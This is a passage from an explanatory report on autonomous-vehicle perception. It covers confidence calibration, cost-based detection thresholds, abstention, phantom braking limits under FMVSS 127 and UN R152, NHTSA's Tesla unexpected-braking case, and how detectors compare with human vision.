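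A change of city had a similar effect. When the camera detector was trained on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, its error was 10.1% with raw scores and 5.1% after isotonic regression fitted on the Boston scenes. A new correction would need labelled data from Singapore. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that recalibrating is difficult without labels from the new conditions, which a car that drives into fog does not have.

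In these figures, a detection counts as correct if it is within 2 m of the true centre. Beemelmanns and colleagues also calculate a location-aware error, in which a detection gets full credit at the true centre, half at 1 m and none at 2 m. Suppose ten detections each have a score of 0.9, and nine of them match a real object but are 1 m off. The ordinary calibration error is zero, but the location-aware error is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, or 45%.

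Isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's location-aware error only from 27% to 23%, partly because it fits the scores to whether a detection matches a real object, not to how accurately the object is located. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.9 from this detector therefore isn't enough to determine whether a pedestrian is on the kerb or in the lane.

### Setting the threshold by cost

If the scores are calibrated, the developer can derive the threshold from the losses caused by the two errors. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss.

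Suppose a box contains a real pedestrian with probability p. If the car ignores the box, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false detection. Braking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false detection, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write the same rule as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false detections the developer would accept to avoid one miss.

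Any threshold on calibrated scores therefore implies how bad a false detection is relative to a missed one. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. The 0.75 that Vassilev and colleagues required for a stop sign would treat a false sign as three times as bad as a missed one. They weren't trying to set that ratio, and their scores weren't necessarily calibrated, but a developer who adopted 0.75 as a braking threshold would have to defend it.

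### Why an engineer would hesitate

Suppose a car encounters 10,000 boxes that each have a 0.2% chance of being a pedestrian. If it ignores them all, it misses 20 people, which the rule treats as equivalent to 20,000 false detections. If it brakes for them all, 9,980 of the stops are unnecessary. Under the rule, the car should brake, because 9,980 is less than 20,000. But the rule gives every false detection the same weight, even though one unnecessary stop in a day is only a nuisance and a hundred would make the car unusable.

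Real detectors produce false alarms on this scale. Taylor and colleagues lowered a standard camera detector's confidence threshold until it missed at most about 20% of objects at night. Depending on the conditions, it then produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A threshold low enough to miss far fewer objects would presumably produce even more.

The engineer also has little evidence that scores near 0.1% are accurate. Among 1,000 boxes that each have a true probability of 0.1%, we would expect one real object, and there is a 37% chance of finding none. Estimating such a probability with any precision takes tens of thousands of labelled boxes. Calibration tests usually concentrate on much higher scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues, for example, averaged calibration error over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, and even the lowest of these is 50 times the engineer's 0.1% threshold. An average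 error of 3 percentage points, good by their standards, would be 30 times that threshold.

The costs are also hard to establish. The threshold is 1% if a miss is 100 times as costly as a false detection, and 0.01% if it is 10,000 times as costly. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) says these costs are hard to define and limits errors instead, for example to 1% of objects missed. The developer then has to justify the 1%, which again means deriving a performance target from acceptable risk.

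The rule is most useful for eliminating thresholds that nobody could justify. It also shows how much the choice of threshold depends on what the car does with a detection. A false detection is much more harmful if the car brakes hard than if the tracker only monitors the spot for a few more frames.

### Slowing down or asking for help

A system can abstain when it is not confident enough in either answer. The car can then slow down, hand control to a person inside or ask a remote assistant for help. Guo and colleagues suggest that the car should rely more on its other sensors when the network can't confidently tell whether there is an obstacle.

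Abstention adds another option, which is to slow down. Suppose a false emergency stop has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 1,000, and slowing down has a loss of 0.1 and always gives the car enough time to find out what is there. If p is the probability that the box is a pedestrian, ignoring the box has the lowest expected loss only when p × 1,000 is less than 0.1, which means p is below 0.01%. An emergency stop has the lowest expected loss only when 1 − p is less than 0.1, which means p is above 90%. Between those probabilities, the car should slow down. It no longer has to brake hard for a box with a 0.2% chance of being a pedestrian, but it slows down for some boxes that the simple rule would have ignored.

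The drawback then is how often the car abstains. A car that slows down for ten seconds every minute forces other drivers to react to it. The developer therefore needs to limit the abstention rate as well as the error rate, or the system could achieve an excellent error rate by abstaining almost all the time.

Asking a person also takes time. At 30 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 22 m away in 2.6 seconds, which is hardly enough for a remote assistant to look at the image and answer. Remote help is better suited to a car that has already stopped, for example behind a lorry that might be parked. If 1,000 cars each ask for 30 seconds of help once an hour, they occupy more than eight people on average. Remote assistants can also be wrong, as one was about a school bus.

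When uncertain detections are deleted, the planning software treats the space as empty, so deletion is not abstention in this sense. It can also remove most of the correct detections. In frame-by-frame tests by Patel and Jung, thresholds that still kept wrong detections within 1% after conditions changed discarded at least 71% of the correct ones.

### Thresholds that vary

*Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) notes that distant objects receive lower confidence scores even when the detection is correct, so a single threshold discards too many of them. In the paper's example, a car might fill 200 × 150 pixels of a camera image at 10 m but only 25 × 18 at 80 m.

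Their solution applies the cost rule separately at each distance d. For each distance, the threshold is the lowest score s at which

P(true | s, d)/P(false | s, d) ≥ C_FP/C_FN

The developer estimates these probabilities from labelled data and fits a smooth curve through the thresholds. For example, if a false detection is as bad as a missed one, the threshold is the score at which half the boxes are real. That score might be 0.5 for nearby boxes and 0.3 for distant ones, so the threshold would fall with distance. In the most favourable reported result, the adjusted thresholds recovered 95 true detections for every additional false one.

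This adjustment would be unnecessary if scores were calibrated at every distance and each kind of error always did the same amount of harm. Sbeyti and Klein assume the harm is constant, but on the road it also depends on distance. At 30 km/h, a car needs almost ten seconds to reach a pedestrian 80 m away, so a miss in one frame does little harm. At 22 m, the same miss may come at the last moment when braking would still help. Distant objects get lower scores, which is a reason to lower the threshold far away, but nearby misses do more harm, which is a reason to lower it close to the car. A developer who considers only one of these could move the threshold in the wrong direction.

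Thresholds can also vary by class. If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and missing a traffic cone is 20 times as bad, the thresholds are about 0.1% and 5%. Rare classes may need lower thresholds too. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested no threshold above 0.60 because higher ones risked removing all predictions for some rare classes. However, class-specific thresholds depend on the model predicting the right class. If it labels a pedestrian as a cone with a score of 3%, the car applies the 5% threshold and discards the detection.

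Weather is harder to handle because the car first has to recognise it. For a limit of 20% missed objects, Taylor and colleagues found that with a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses just under 20% in all four conditions, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. But their camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably identify fog, so a car might use the wrong threshold.

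They propose to avoid the problem by estimating a probability for each box without using a weather label. The estimate uses 68 features, including the box's size and position and how crowded the scene is. The cost rule then applies to that probability. The estimate still has to be accurate in weather that differs from the weather in the data used to fit it.

### Unfamiliar objects with high scores

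A detector trained on cars, pedestrians and bicycles can only label what it detects as one of those three classes. If it encounters a horse-drawn cart, it may report a car with a score of 0.95. The score reflects how much the cart resembles a car compared with the other classes, and doesn't measure whether the cart resembles anything in the training data. Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection*, call false detections with overconfident scores a major challenge for deep-learning detectors. Raising the threshold does little to remove these detections, since they can score as high as correct ones.

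Melotti and colleagues replaced the last step, which turns logits into scores, with a probabilistic layer that needs no retraining. On KITTI, this lowered the scores of false detections without worsening performance on correct ones. However, they tested it on a standard dataset, not on objects absent from the training data.

Beemelmanns and colleagues measure familiarity directly. Their detectors represent each possible object as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers model how these lists are distributed for correctly detected training objects, then correct a new object's score according to whether its list falls in a dense or a sparse region. On corrupted data, this reduced the camera detector's calibration error only from 7.4% to 7.2%. In the transfer from Boston to Singapore, the reduction was larger, from 5.1% to 3.6%. Much of the evidence for such methods comes from image classification,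 where *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) calls for more tests on real rather than artificial changes in conditions.

Another common remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, six networks together were no better calibrated than one, and the camera detector's mean average precision fell from 38% to 33%. The researchers blame the step that merges the networks' boxes, which often combined neighbouring objects into one.

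Lowering the score of an unfamiliar object can be dangerous. If the threshold is 0.6 and the correction reduces the cart's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the car reports an empty road, whereas before it reported the cart with the wrong label. The correction improves safety only if a low score makes the car more cautious, which is how abstention is supposed to work.

### Objects without a score

Suppose ten pedestrians are in view and the model reports six of them, each with a score of 1.0. All six detections are correct, so the calibration error is zero even though the model missed four people.

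The main limit of any criterion based on confidence is that scores are evidence only about the objects a model reports, not about those it misses. A miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it, so the car has no low score that could make it slow down. Guo and colleagues' advice to use other sensors when the network is unsure whether an obstacle is present has the same problem, because a typical detector provides no confidence in absence. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues also identified the neglect of misses as one of the flaws in the usual tests of calibration.

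*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) presents a detector that estimates the probability that a region is empty. For every pixel, the model predicts a density of object centres. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of centres there, Λ, and the probability that there are none is e^(−Λ). If Λ is 0.05 for a patch of road, the probability that the patch contains no centre is about 95%. A fuller version also accounts for object size, since a lorry can block a patch without having its centre there.

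Riedlinger and colleagues tested the fuller version on random patches of 1,000 pixels in street images from German cities. Its calibration error was between 7% and 11%, depending on the underlying network. They report an error of 99% for two conventional detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. These detectors aren't designed to give a probability for a whole patch, so they constructed one by treating neighbouring positions as independent. If each of 1,000 positions has a 99% probability of being empty, multiplying these probabilities gives only a 0.004% probability that the whole patch is empty. The 99% error therefore shows that conventional scores can't be converted into a probability of free space this way, not that the detectors are wrong about 99% of patches.

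The new model is less accurate at ordinary detection, with a mean average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet. It also learns from labelled objects what an occupied patch looks like, so if something on the road resembles none of them, the predicted density there may be close to zero. The model would then assign high confidence to the road being clear.

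## Limiting false detections

A lower confidence threshold lets through more false detections, so the developer needs a limit on these as well as on misses. This limit is hard to choose because most false detections have no effect on the drive, but a few make the car brake hard on a motorway.

### What a phantom does to a moving car

The planning software treats a falsely detected object in the car's path like a real obstacle, so the car brakes, swerves or stops. Braking mainly endangers the people behind. If the following driver reacts after τ seconds and then brakes exactly as the car in front did, the gap between them shrinks by Δv × τ, where Δv is the speed the front car lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 m when the front car needlessly slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s). At 70 mph, a driver one second behind has 31 m, so this is frightening but leaves room. If the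 front car brakes to a standstill from that speed, the following driver needs 47 m and will hit it unless they can brake harder than it did.

The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB Investigation Closes* describes more than 20 reports of an electric car braking with nothing in the way, sometimes to a full stop. On slippery roads, false braking can also make a heavy truck lose control. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.

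Swerving around an object that isn't there can take the car into a lane with real traffic, and stopping for it blocks the road. A human driver can override false braking by pressing the accelerator, but a car without a driver may stay stopped in its lane until the detection disappears or a remote assistant intervenes.

Drivers who lose patience may also switch the function off, and then it can't help them in a real emergency. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, warns against false braking frequent enough to "encourage the driver to switch the system off".

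### Four ways to state the same rate

A false-detection limit needs a denominator, and the same system can look excellent or terrible depending on which one is used. Suppose a car averages 50 km/h, processes 10 images a second, and brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there once every 10,000 km and for a real emergency once every 50,000 km.

| Denominator | False braking |
|---|---|
| Per image | 1 in 7.2 million |
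| Per kilometre | 1 in 10,000 |
| Per hour | 1 in 200 |
| Per emergency braking | 5 in 6 |

Perception teams usually count false detections per image because they can do so on a test set without driving a car. The best pedestrian detector in the comparison described earlier produced 0.48 per image, or more than 17,000 an hour at 10 images a second. A car would brake far less often than that, because many false detections are off its path or disappear at once, and a single poster of a person can be counted 50 times in 50 successive images.

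Rates per kilometre are easy to compare with accident statistics, but they depend on speed. A car that brakes falsely once every 100 hours does so every 2,000 km in city traffic at 20 km/h and every 10,000 km on a motorway at 100 km/h. A manufacturer could therefore report a rate five times lower by testing its fleet on motorways instead of in city traffic.

The rate of false alarms per braking event is closest to what a driver experiences. If five of six emergency stops are unnecessary, the driver will learn to distrust the system, however rare the stops are. But this rate also depends on how dangerous the traffic is. If the same car moves to a city where it meets a real emergency every 5,000 km, only one stop in three is unnecessary, although the car makes as many unnecessary stops per kilometre as before.

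### Waiting for three frames

The stop-sign requirement discussed earlier appears to allow a model to report phantoms in at most 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, a model at that limit would report phantoms in 360 of the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. Many phantoms last only a frame or two, so the simplest defence is to react only to objects that appear in several consecutive frames.

If errors are independent, the chance of three false frames in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Requiring three detections in a row before the car reacts, which takes one line of code, therefore cuts the rate of reactions to false detections by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.036 an hour, or one every 28 hours.

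Like misses, however, false detections tend to occur in consecutive frames, for example when a shadow or a reflection causes them. Let q be the chance that a false frame is followed by another. The 360 false frames then form 360 × (1 − q) runs, and a fraction q² of these runs last at least three frames, so the car reacts 360 × (1 − q) × q² times an hour.

| Chance that a phantom persists into the next frame | Separate phantoms per hour | Phantoms that pass the filter per hour |
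|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 356 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 324 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 180 | 45 |
| 80% | 72 | 46 |
| 90% | 36 | 29 |

All five rows have the same false-detection rate per frame. A developer who assumes independence when the true value of q is 50% will underestimate the number of reactions by a factor of more than a thousand. The filter hardly helps against the longest phantoms, which are also the most likely to make the car brake long enough to matter.

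The filter also delays the response to real pedestrians. A car that waits for three frames may not react until 0.3 seconds after someone comes into view, and at 50 km/h it travels about 4 m in that time. If braking at 7 m/s² would otherwise have stopped it just short of the pedestrian, it now hits them at about 27 km/h.

The filter's delay is much longer for pedestrians who are hard to detect, and the model already tends to detect them late. If the model detects a half-hidden person in 50% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, it needs 14 frames on average to get three detections in a row. That takes 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m.

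A developer can make waiting to confirm an object less dangerous by letting the car ease off the accelerator after one frame and brake fully only after three. Doing nothing until the object is confirmed can be fatal. Uber's test car had a one-second delay of this kind when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### The American limit: 0.25 g

Regulators have had to address false braking in automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a human driver has not reacted in time. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 limits false braking with two track tests. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes the test set-ups in detail.

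In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate laid flat on the road, like those used to cover trenches during roadworks. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick. It is harmless to drive over, but steel reflects radar strongly, so a poor system may mistake it for a stopped vehicle. In the other test, the car drives at 80 km/h between two stationary dummy cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 m apart. The system has to recognise that neither dummy car is in its path.

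The car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to the deceleration the driver's braking would produce. Testers run each set-up with and without driver braking. In the runs with braking, they press the pedal when the car is 1.1 seconds from the obstacle, hard enough to slow an unassisted car at an average of 0.4 g. These runs can show whether a system wrongly boosts a driver's gentle braking into an emergency stop.

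The limit allows false braking that the driver would certainly feel and the driver behind might notice. A car that lost 10 mph over two seconds in front of the plate would pass if it braked evenly, since that takes only 0.23 g.

The standard also forbids manufacturers to provide an off switch, with few exceptions, such as for police cars and towing. A driver annoyed by false braking can't disable the system, so the manufacturer is more responsible for keeping false braking rare.

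### Why carmakers object

The same standard requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from speeds up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, wrote to Congress in June 2024 that driving under the standard would become "unpredictable, erratic", according to its *Statement on NHTSA’s rejection of automatic emergency braking petition*. The association has an obvious interest in a weaker rule, and its statement contains no measured rate of false braking, but a stricter braking requirement can cause more false braking.

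The earlier a system has to start braking, the more often it will brake for a collision that would not have happened. To stop in time from 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 9 m/s² must start braking 0.8 seconds before the collision would occur. From 80 km/h, it must start 1.2 seconds before. In the additional 0.4 seconds, the driver might still steer around the obstacle or the car ahead might turn off.

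The original 2020 text of UN Regulation No. 152 requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only from speeds up to 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, it allows an impact at up to 35 km/h. A system designed to that limit can wait longer before it brakes, but collisions are more severe when the danger is real.

To limit false braking, the UN regulation says the manufacturer must design the system to avoid automatic braking "in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision", and must demonstrate this for scenarios listed in an appendix. This general duty does not itself include a deceleration limit like the American 0.25 g. It defines an error by a driver's judgement, so braking for a real object may count as false if a driver would have seen no danger.

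According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan objected that the original false-reaction scenarios came from a regulation for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had verified whether they suited cars in towns. Revised provisions for assessing false reactions took effect in September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. India's counterpart, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026), refers to the UN regulation and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios.

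Under the 2020 UN text, manufacturers may provide an off switch, but it must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h. The system comes back on the next time the car starts.

The UN regulation has been in force since January 2020. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS 127 in May 2024, but carmakers don't have to comply until September 2029, and that date may change. The carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

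On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which systems struggled with real obstacles at high speeds and in low light. The agency still seems to be looking for evidence on false detections. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA might reconsider if stakeholders can demonstrate that unexpected braking poses significant risks.

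### What a few track tests can show

The American tests use two set-ups, one with a steel plate and one with parked cars, each run with and without the driver braking. If each of the four combinations is run once, a car that brakes falsely in half of such encounters would still pass them all 6% of the time, so four clean runs are weak evidence even about steel plates and parked cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely at fewer than 1% of plates, a tester would need about 300 clean runs.

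Track tests are even less informative about false braking on ordinary roads. If the target is one event per 10,000 km, the car must drive about 30,000 km without one, according to the formula from the derivation of validation targets. A test run covers the last 111 m before the obstacle, so 30,000 km would take about 270,000 runs. These runs would also have to include many kinds of road, because repeating an identical run mostly gives the same result.

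The test conditions leave out many likely causes of phantom braking. Testers drive in a straight line in daylight, on a dry surface, without rain, fog or a low sun ahead, and never beneath a bridge or an overhead sign. Land Line reports that truckers who commented on a proposed braking rule for heavy trucks named overpass shadows and guardrails on curves as triggers of false braking. A car could brake at every overpass shadow and still comply with the limit on false activation.

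The tests are still useful because they can expose a systematic fault. A system that mistakes every steel plate for a stopped car, for example, will fail on the first run. But the tests can't estimate the rate of false reactions, and neither regulation's requirement on false reactions sets a rate per hour or per kilometre. To estimate the rate, a regulator has to look at cars already on the road.

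### The Tesla investigation

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints in nine months and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. Owners said the cars braked at highway speed without warning, often several times on one drive.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, gives a slightly lower count of 314 complaints when the case opened and lists 695,000 cars. It also makes clear that the fault was separate from AEB. The cars braked only while a driver-assistance feature was on, such as adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead.

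A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 10 mph in three seconds takes 0.15 g, which feels like ordinary braking, while losing 20 mph in one second takes 0.9 g, close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. The closing document doesn't break the reports down by severity.

Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some patterns in Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a plausible cause, though NHTSA doesn't name it as one. Radar doesn't detect shadows, so it could have contradicted a camera that mistook one for an obstacle.

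Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, but complaints continued. NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter of 4 May that it had received 758 complaints, more than twice as many as when it opened the investigation. By the time the investigation closed, NHTSA had 1,182. Tesla's own records contained 25,731 reports, and the combined total without duplicates was 25,900. NHTSA identified no crashes among them.

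New reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 and announced it on 2 July, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency ordered no recall but said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

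### How much false braking is tolerable

NHTSA based its decision on the consequences of the braking and on the falling number of reports. The cars stayed in their lanes, did not come to a complete stop and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. By the gap formula above, if the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a loss of 10 to 20 mph shortens the gap by 7 to 13 m, and most following drivers on a highway leave more room than that.

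NHTSA's investigation of Freightliner trucks suggests that the severity of false braking matters more than the number of complaints. The agency opened it in May 2023 with only 18 complaints of false emergency braking, but some of those trucks had come to a complete stop in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line, so its outcome is not yet known. By contrast, NHTSA closed the Tesla case despite 25,900 reports of mild braking.

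If Tesla's 25,900 reports were a fair sample of false braking events, the absence of crashes would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than roughly one event in 8,600 leads to a crash. ISO 21448's example limits false emergency braking to the rate of human-caused rear-end collisions, which in effect treats every false braking as a crash. For mild braking that a driver can override, that limit looks thousands of times too strict.

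The same calculation is less reassuring for a driverless fleet. If its cars braked falsely once every 1,000 miles, the Tesla figures could not rule out a resulting crash every 8.6 million miles. A driverless car also has nobody to override the braking by pressing the accelerator, so it might lose more speed each time or stop. The developer would have to show separately that its false braking is as short and mild as Tesla's typically was.

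The complaints also do not show how often the cars braked falsely. In 2025, there were 19 complaints for 695,000 cars. If every car had braked falsely once that year, about one owner in 37,000 would have complained. If only 1,000 cars had done so, about one in 53 would have complained. The count is consistent with both cases, and nobody has published how far the cars drove with the function switched on.

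The number of complaints also depends on publicity and on where people complain. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, which may explain why the total doubled just after Tesla released its updates. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports went directly to NHTSA, so a regulator that relied only on complaints sent to it would have seen a small part of the problem.

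The software updates probably explain part of the decline to three reports. But owners may also have grown used to the braking, decided that complaining was pointless or stopped using cruise control because of it. If they stopped using it, the drop in reports would result from one of the harms that a limit is supposed to prevent.

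## Comparing the model with human eyesight

Any limit on misses or false detections needs a justification, and human eyesight could provide one. The argument is that if the model sees at least as well as a person, it makes no more errors than society already accepts from drivers.

Seeing as well as a person can mean several things. The model might miss no more pedestrians than a person does in the same images. Its accuracy might hold up in as much blur, fog or darkness as a person's does. Or it might detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to start braking where a human driver would.

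A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), its software takes 0.4 seconds to process an image, and a human driver takes one second to react. The car covers 5.6 m before the software brakes and 13.9 m before the driver does. The model can therefore detect a pedestrian from 8 m closer than the driver and still start braking at the same point. The experiments below measure the first two abilities, which researchers can test with only pictures and a screen.

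### Counting missed pedestrians

The best-known human baseline for pedestrian detection comes from Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* They used the Caltech benchmark, a set of videos recorded from a car in Los Angeles, and asked experts to mark every pedestrian in its 4,024 test frames. The experts saw the frames in random order so that, like most detectors of the time, they couldn't use motion. For each pedestrian, they drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box. Two annotators both marked about 10% of the images, and their results differed by a single box.

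At a recall of about 95%, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts who served as the human baseline.

Seven years later, Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023) reported in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* that their detector had an average miss rate of 0.87%, compared with 0.88% for people. The result is a tie. If the test frames average about 0.32 pedestrians each, the paper's figure for Caltech, they contain roughly 1,300 pedestrians, and a difference of 0.01 percentage points amounts to an eighth of one pedestrian.

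It is also fragile, because it depends heavily on the training data. The table shows how the same design performed on Caltech after different kinds of training.

| Training images | Average miss rate on Caltech |
|---|---|
| Euro City Persons (31 European cities), then Caltech | 1.0% |
| Caltech only | 3.1% |
| CityPersons (27 cities) only | 11.7% |
| Euro City Persons only | 13.1% |
| *Human baseline* | *0.88%* |

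The result in the first row is separate from the 0.87% and would put the detector slightly behind people. The experts needed no training images from Los Angeles, but without those images the detector missed 13 to 15 times as many pedestrians as the experts did. A car that drives into a city where its detector wasn't trained is in the same position as the last two detectors.

The tie also applies only to pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. When 20% to 65% of the body was visible, the detector's best miss rate on Caltech was 19.5%. Khan and colleagues used only daytime scenes, so their result is not evidence about performance in the dark.

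Further tests on Caltech may reveal little more about the gap between people and machines. The 2020 survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* described performance on Caltech as close to saturation. On CityPersons, which has more crowded scenes, Khan and colleagues' detector still had a miss rate of 6.4% on the official test set.

### Recognising distorted images

Tolerance of bad conditions is harder to compare, because the tester has to degrade the images in a controlled way. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues applied twelve kinds of distortion, such as blur, low contrast and noise, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. In 82,880 trials, people and three well-known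 networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur and noise.

Training on distorted images let networks outperform people, but only on the kind of distortion in the training set. A network trained on images with uniform noise (random changes to every pixel's brightness) beat people on such images. Another network, trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), did no better on uniform noise than guessing among the 16 categories, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. If a developer trains a model on artificial rain and it then outperforms people in artificial rain, that is therefore little evidence of how well it will perform in sleet.

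Newer models learn from enormous collections of web images, which already contain blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six highly artificial distortions that such models were unlikely to have encountered. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The study tested 58 models and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds per image and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best models matched or beat the best people.

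This is strong evidence against the idea that people always cope better with unfamiliar images. It is less relevant to driving, because car cameras don't produce mosaics of other pictures, and the categories in both experiments include cars but not pedestrians. Classifying an image is also easier than finding an unknown number of people in a street.

### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

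A developer who wants to use such measurements needs a pass mark. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They tried this on the simple task of deciding whether an image contains a car.

The developer first selects distortions that could cause a hazard. Hu and colleagues started with 50 that were available in software libraries and compared them with a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept 31 that were relevant to safety and could vary continuously. They tested eight of these, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and noise, but not fog.

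The next step is to measure how much each distortion changes an image to the human eye. The software setting is a poor guide, because brightening a dark image can make a car easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides it. Hu and colleagues instead use a published formula, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), that estimates how well the visual information in the original survives. The visual change is

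Δv = 1 − VIF

and it is set to zero if people couldn't notice the change or if it improves the image. A value near 1 means that almost nothing of the original is left.

About 2,000 people then looked at original and distorted images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same image. Each distortion had 1,000 pairs of images, and five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total.

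To find the limit of human tolerance, the developer sorts the distorted images by visual change (Δv) and finds the point where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this happened at Δv = 0.84, so people could tolerate a great deal of it. The model must therefore be at least as accurate over all frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals.

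A second requirement is consistency, meaning that the model should give a distorted image the same label as the original within a similar range, which extends to 0.91 for frost. This test doesn't require correct labels, so a developer can run it on unlabelled images from the road.

Finally, the developer checks the model on random batches of images. If Δm is the average loss of accuracy and σ its standard deviation, the model passes with 95% confidence when

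Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, noise reduced accuracy from 99.53% to 99.08%, so Δm was 0.0045. With σ at 0.0061, the sum is 0.0145 and the model fails. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with this confidence.

This poor result is partly due to the statistics. With the same σ, a model would need to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet-50 was wrong on only 0.47% of the clean images, so it could not improve that much. Larger batches would reduce σ and make the test fairer. Still, models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, lost 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and those trained on a set of tiny, blurry images lost 0.8 to 8 points.

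### What the requirement lets through

A model can meet the paper's accuracy requirement and still miss cars that any person can see, because the requirement only compares the model's accuracy on distorted images with its accuracy on the originals. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model recognises the car in one of three original images and in a third of the distorted versions, and it passes because its accuracy did not drop. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a minimum accuracy on the original images, which could come from the same human experiment.

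An average over the whole tolerated range can also hide a sharp drop at the upper end. ResNet-50's loss of 0.45 points could be spread evenly across the images, or it could be a loss of 9 points on the most distorted 5% and none on the rest. The second case is much worse for a car in worsening weather, so the developer should test the upper end of the range separately.

The human limit depends on how many people take part. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on the originals and the developer has 250 answers for each small range of visual change. Their accuracy must fall by about 2.3 percentage points before the drop is statistically significant. With 2,500 answers, a drop of 0.7 points is enough. A larger experiment therefore tends to find a lower human limit, which makes the requirement on the model easier to meet. The developer could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop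 counts as harmful, for instance two points.

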